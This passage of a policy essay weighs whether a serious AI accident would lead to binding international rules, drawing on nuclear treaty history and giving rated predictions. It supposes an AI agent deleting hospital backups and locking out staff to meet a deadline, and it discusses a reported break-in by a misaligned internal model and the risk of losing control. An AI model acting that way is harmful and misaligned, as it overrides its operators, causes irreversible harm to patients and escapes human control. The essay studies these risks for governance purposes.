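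The treaty proposed by Scholefield and her co-authors would make audits compulsory for models above the limit. Auditors would examine the model, the company's information security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that study and test models) could halt development if the risk was unacceptable. The treaty would combine compulsory outside review with an international regulator, neither of which governments have ever accepted worldwide for reactors.

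The auditors would also have less to measure against than a nuclear review team, which has more than 200 IAEA standards. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the science of testing AI models is immature. Small changes in the wording of a test can change the result, and the British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. One proposed response is to make the developer prove its model is safe, much as a power company must satisfy its regulator before it gets a licence.

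The idea of an international monopoly has a nuclear precedent in the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in 1946. The plan would have given an international organisation control of all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz cites one study's conclusion that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China could easily take the same view of an AI treaty that froze the current ranking of developers. Hatz still finds such failures useful, partly because they show that governments will seriously discuss radical ideas for a short time after a new technology shocks them.

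### Five predictions

The predictions below cover the five years after an AI failure that kills dozens of people, or shuts down essential services in several countries, and that people then bring under control. The probabilities are rough judgements, because two reactor accidents are too few to calculate them from.

| Prediction | Nuclear precedent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The first new international rule is a duty or promise to report incidents, based on an existing text | The Early Notification Convention, 1986 | 80% |
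| Its trigger is vague and it exempts military systems | The same convention | 90% |
| No worldwide rule makes developers or governments admit outside reviewers | The IAEA action plan, 2011 | 85% |
| The United States or China blocks or weakens strict rules for systems already in use | The Swiss amendment, 2013 to 2015 | 65% |
| Governments settle for a declaration instead of binding technical rules | The Vienna Declaration, 2015 | 75% |

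At least one of the five predictions is probably wrong. If they were independent, the chance of all five coming true would be about 30 percent. The actual chance is somewhat higher, because a government that refuses outside reviewers will probably refuse binding technical rules too.

Reporting is the easiest thing to agree on because every government wants to know about other countries' accidents, and because negotiators have existing texts to work from. In 1986 they had the IAEA's voluntary guidelines, and for AI they would have the deadlines in the EU code. Reactor operators often have close ties to their governments, but an AI company may know about an incident weeks before any official does. An AI treaty would therefore have to oblige each government to make its companies report incidents to it, as well as to pass those reports on to other countries.

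The safest prediction is that any rules adopted after a serious AI incident would exempt military uses. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence. The exemption would be harder to apply to AI than to reactors, because an army and a hospital can use the same AI model, whereas a naval reactor is plainly military. A company that discovered a dangerous fault through its army contract might have no duty to warn the government of the country where the hospital is.

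The prediction about outside review applies only to worldwide rules. The EU already has the power to evaluate models sold in its market, and the United States could make the accord's audits compulsory at home. A worldwide rule would require American and Chinese officials to let foreigners examine systems that both countries consider important to their security.

The least certain prediction is that rules for existing AI systems will meet resistance. The Swiss amendment met strong opposition partly over the cost of refitting old reactors, and correcting software usually costs far less.

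The last prediction needs some adjustment for AI, which has no worldwide treaty like the one Switzerland tried to amend. More likely, some governments will propose a new treaty with technical requirements, and all the governments involved will then agree instead on principles and promise to report on how they apply them.

### A hypothetical incident

Suppose hospitals in nine countries use an American company's AI agent to maintain their computer systems. In March 2028, the agent deletes backups and locks out hospital staff to finish an upgrade on time. Emergency departments close for four days and thirty patients die, as many people as Chernobyl killed in its first few weeks. The company stops the agent within a week and issues a corrected version.

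If the company had signed the EU's code, it would have to report to the AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved. It might spend much longer arguing that the hospitals had given the agent too much access. It would also have to send California a report within 15 days, or an alert within 24 hours if patients were still in danger. Kenya, where two of the hospitals are, might have its own laws, but no treaty would require the US government to tell Kenyan officials what it had learned from the company.

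That gap would be embarrassing, and political leaders would probably call for a reporting agreement within weeks. Officials would start from the EU code. The United States might accept a duty to report incidents with "significant cross-border effects", because it could decide for itself which effects were significant.

A better trigger would be easy to write. In 1986, Italy, Austria and Switzerland proposed one based on emergency measures. The AI equivalent would be a duty to report whenever a company shuts down or withdraws a system for safety reasons. Nobody would have to estimate the harm first. Companies would object that this would make them hesitate to shut a system down, and the negotiators would probably drop the idea.

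India might ask for the agreement to cover military AI agents. The United States and China would refuse, and the agreement would instead make it optional for governments to report incidents with other systems.

The EU and Kenya might then propose that safety institutes from several countries choose which of the leading developers' agents to test, and test them. American officials could answer that the companies already had outside auditors under the White House accord. In the final text, governments would probably "encourage" developers to invite international reviews. The company responsible for the accident might accept one because it would need to win back its customers.

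By the end of 2028 the dispute would have shifted to the many other agents already working in hospitals, banks and power companies. European governments might want all of them tested against a new standard. Developers could object that the accident's cause had been corrected months ago, and that testing would slow them down while foreign competitors continued. Around 2030 governments would adopt a declaration that new agents should be unable to lock out their human operators, and that older ones should receive "reasonably practicable" changes.

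The EU could restrict the agent in its own market during the first week, without waiting for any of this. The outcome might also change if most of the dead were American, because Congress could then pass binding rules for American companies much faster than governments could negotiate a treaty. Foreign hospitals would also get safer products, although they would have had no say in the rules.

### Where AI differs from reactors

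Far fewer organisations would have to accept rules on the most advanced AI than rules on nuclear power. Power reactors were spread over 26 countries in 1987, while six American companies signed the White House accord and most of their strongest competitors are Chinese. A deal between the American and Chinese governments could therefore cover most leading developers, but either government could make a treaty nearly worthless by staying out.

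Governments that control the supply of AI chips could also deny them to countries that reject inspections, as one proposal modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" suggests. Austria had nothing comparable to withhold when it wanted Soviet reactors inspected. The chips used to train large models come from a concentrated supply chain, which is why one paper that Scholefield and colleagues quote calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Withholding chips would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design many of them, and none on a country that could make its own.

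A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct it quickly, since one change reaches every customer. But a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded and run themselves. Retrofitting those copies is harder than retrofitting a reactor, which stays in one place and has an owner a regulator can find. Quick corrections can also weaken political pressure for compulsory review, because an incident that a company fixes in a week may lose public attention before negotiators meet.

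Private companies own the leading models, and the most dangerous system may be one they have not released. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use only. A treaty covering only products on sale would have missed it, just as the Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves out research reactors. Inspectors who examined unreleased models would see a company's most valuable secrets, so AI companies would resist them more strongly than a power company resists visitors to its control room.

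Rivalry between countries makes compulsory safety review harder to agree on for AI. Western governments helped pay to make Soviet-designed reactors safer without giving Russia any obvious military advantage, but AI safety methods may be harder to separate from the models' capabilities. Hatz describes research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology required a great deal of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The United States and China do not trust each other enough for a treaty with inspections.

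AI accidents are also harder to trace than nuclear ones. Scientists could estimate the source of the 2017 ruthenium cloud from measurements alone. When a hospital network fails, there is no such signal to measure, and investigators would need the company's records to tell whether the cause was a misbehaving agent, a human attacker or a badly configured system.

People can disagree about the cause of an incident even when they know what happened. In September 2026, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's report *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* attributed the Hugging Face incident to a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical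 mystery. The panel did say that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity, so the two accounts are closer than that title suggests. But the panel's account supports new safeguards for AI agents, while its critics' account supports ordinary corporate liability, and a government that wanted neither could use the disagreement as a reason to wait.

The most important difference between an AI accident and the nuclear accidents would be irreversible harm. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, governments were still in control and had years to argue about new rules. The UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control over AI, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. If nobody could stop the first very serious AI accident, predictions about later negotiations would be useless. That possibility is a strong reason to agree on rules before an incident,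 though little in the nuclear record suggests that governments will.

### Whether a disaster would bring binding rules

The case for expecting binding rules is strongest for national law. Within about a year of Fukushima, the US nuclear regulator had ordered American plants to improve their defences, although the accident was in Japan. A single act of Congress could bind all six signatories of the White House accord. Supporters of compulsory reactor inspections had no draft to start from in 1986, but Congress would have one, since senators have already discussed a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models.

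National audit rules adopted after an AI incident could spread to other countries. American companies audited at home would want foreign competitors to face the same expense, and the US government could demand equivalent checks on models sold in the United States. Civil aviation followed a similar path. The United States was assessing foreign regulators in 1992, and worldwide audits became compulsory in 1999. An AI disaster could also do more damage than Chernobyl or Fukushima and hurt many countries at once, so fewer governments could dismiss it as someone else's mistake.

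Those who doubt that a disaster would be enough can point to what governments did in 2026. Experts had warned about AI agents for years before agents broke into real organisations, yet the Senate talks failed within weeks of looking promising. The disagreement over state laws might outlast a worse incident, because it concerns who should regulate AI as well as how dangerous it is.

A disaster could even strengthen the case for moving faster. In their statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI noted that "American labs are not the only research labs" and endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a reasonable argument for looking for weaknesses before an attacker finds them, but politicians who feared falling behind a rival might also use it to oppose independent audits, which it does not justify.

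Those who expect a serious AI incident to produce national rules have the better case, as do those who doubt it would produce worldwide ones. If an incident killed dozens of Americans, it seems more likely than not that the United States would adopt binding federal rules within two years. Compulsory outside review of AI developers everywhere seems much less likely, at perhaps 15 percent within five years. The most plausible route would be for the United States to require audits at home and then bar models from countries that did not.
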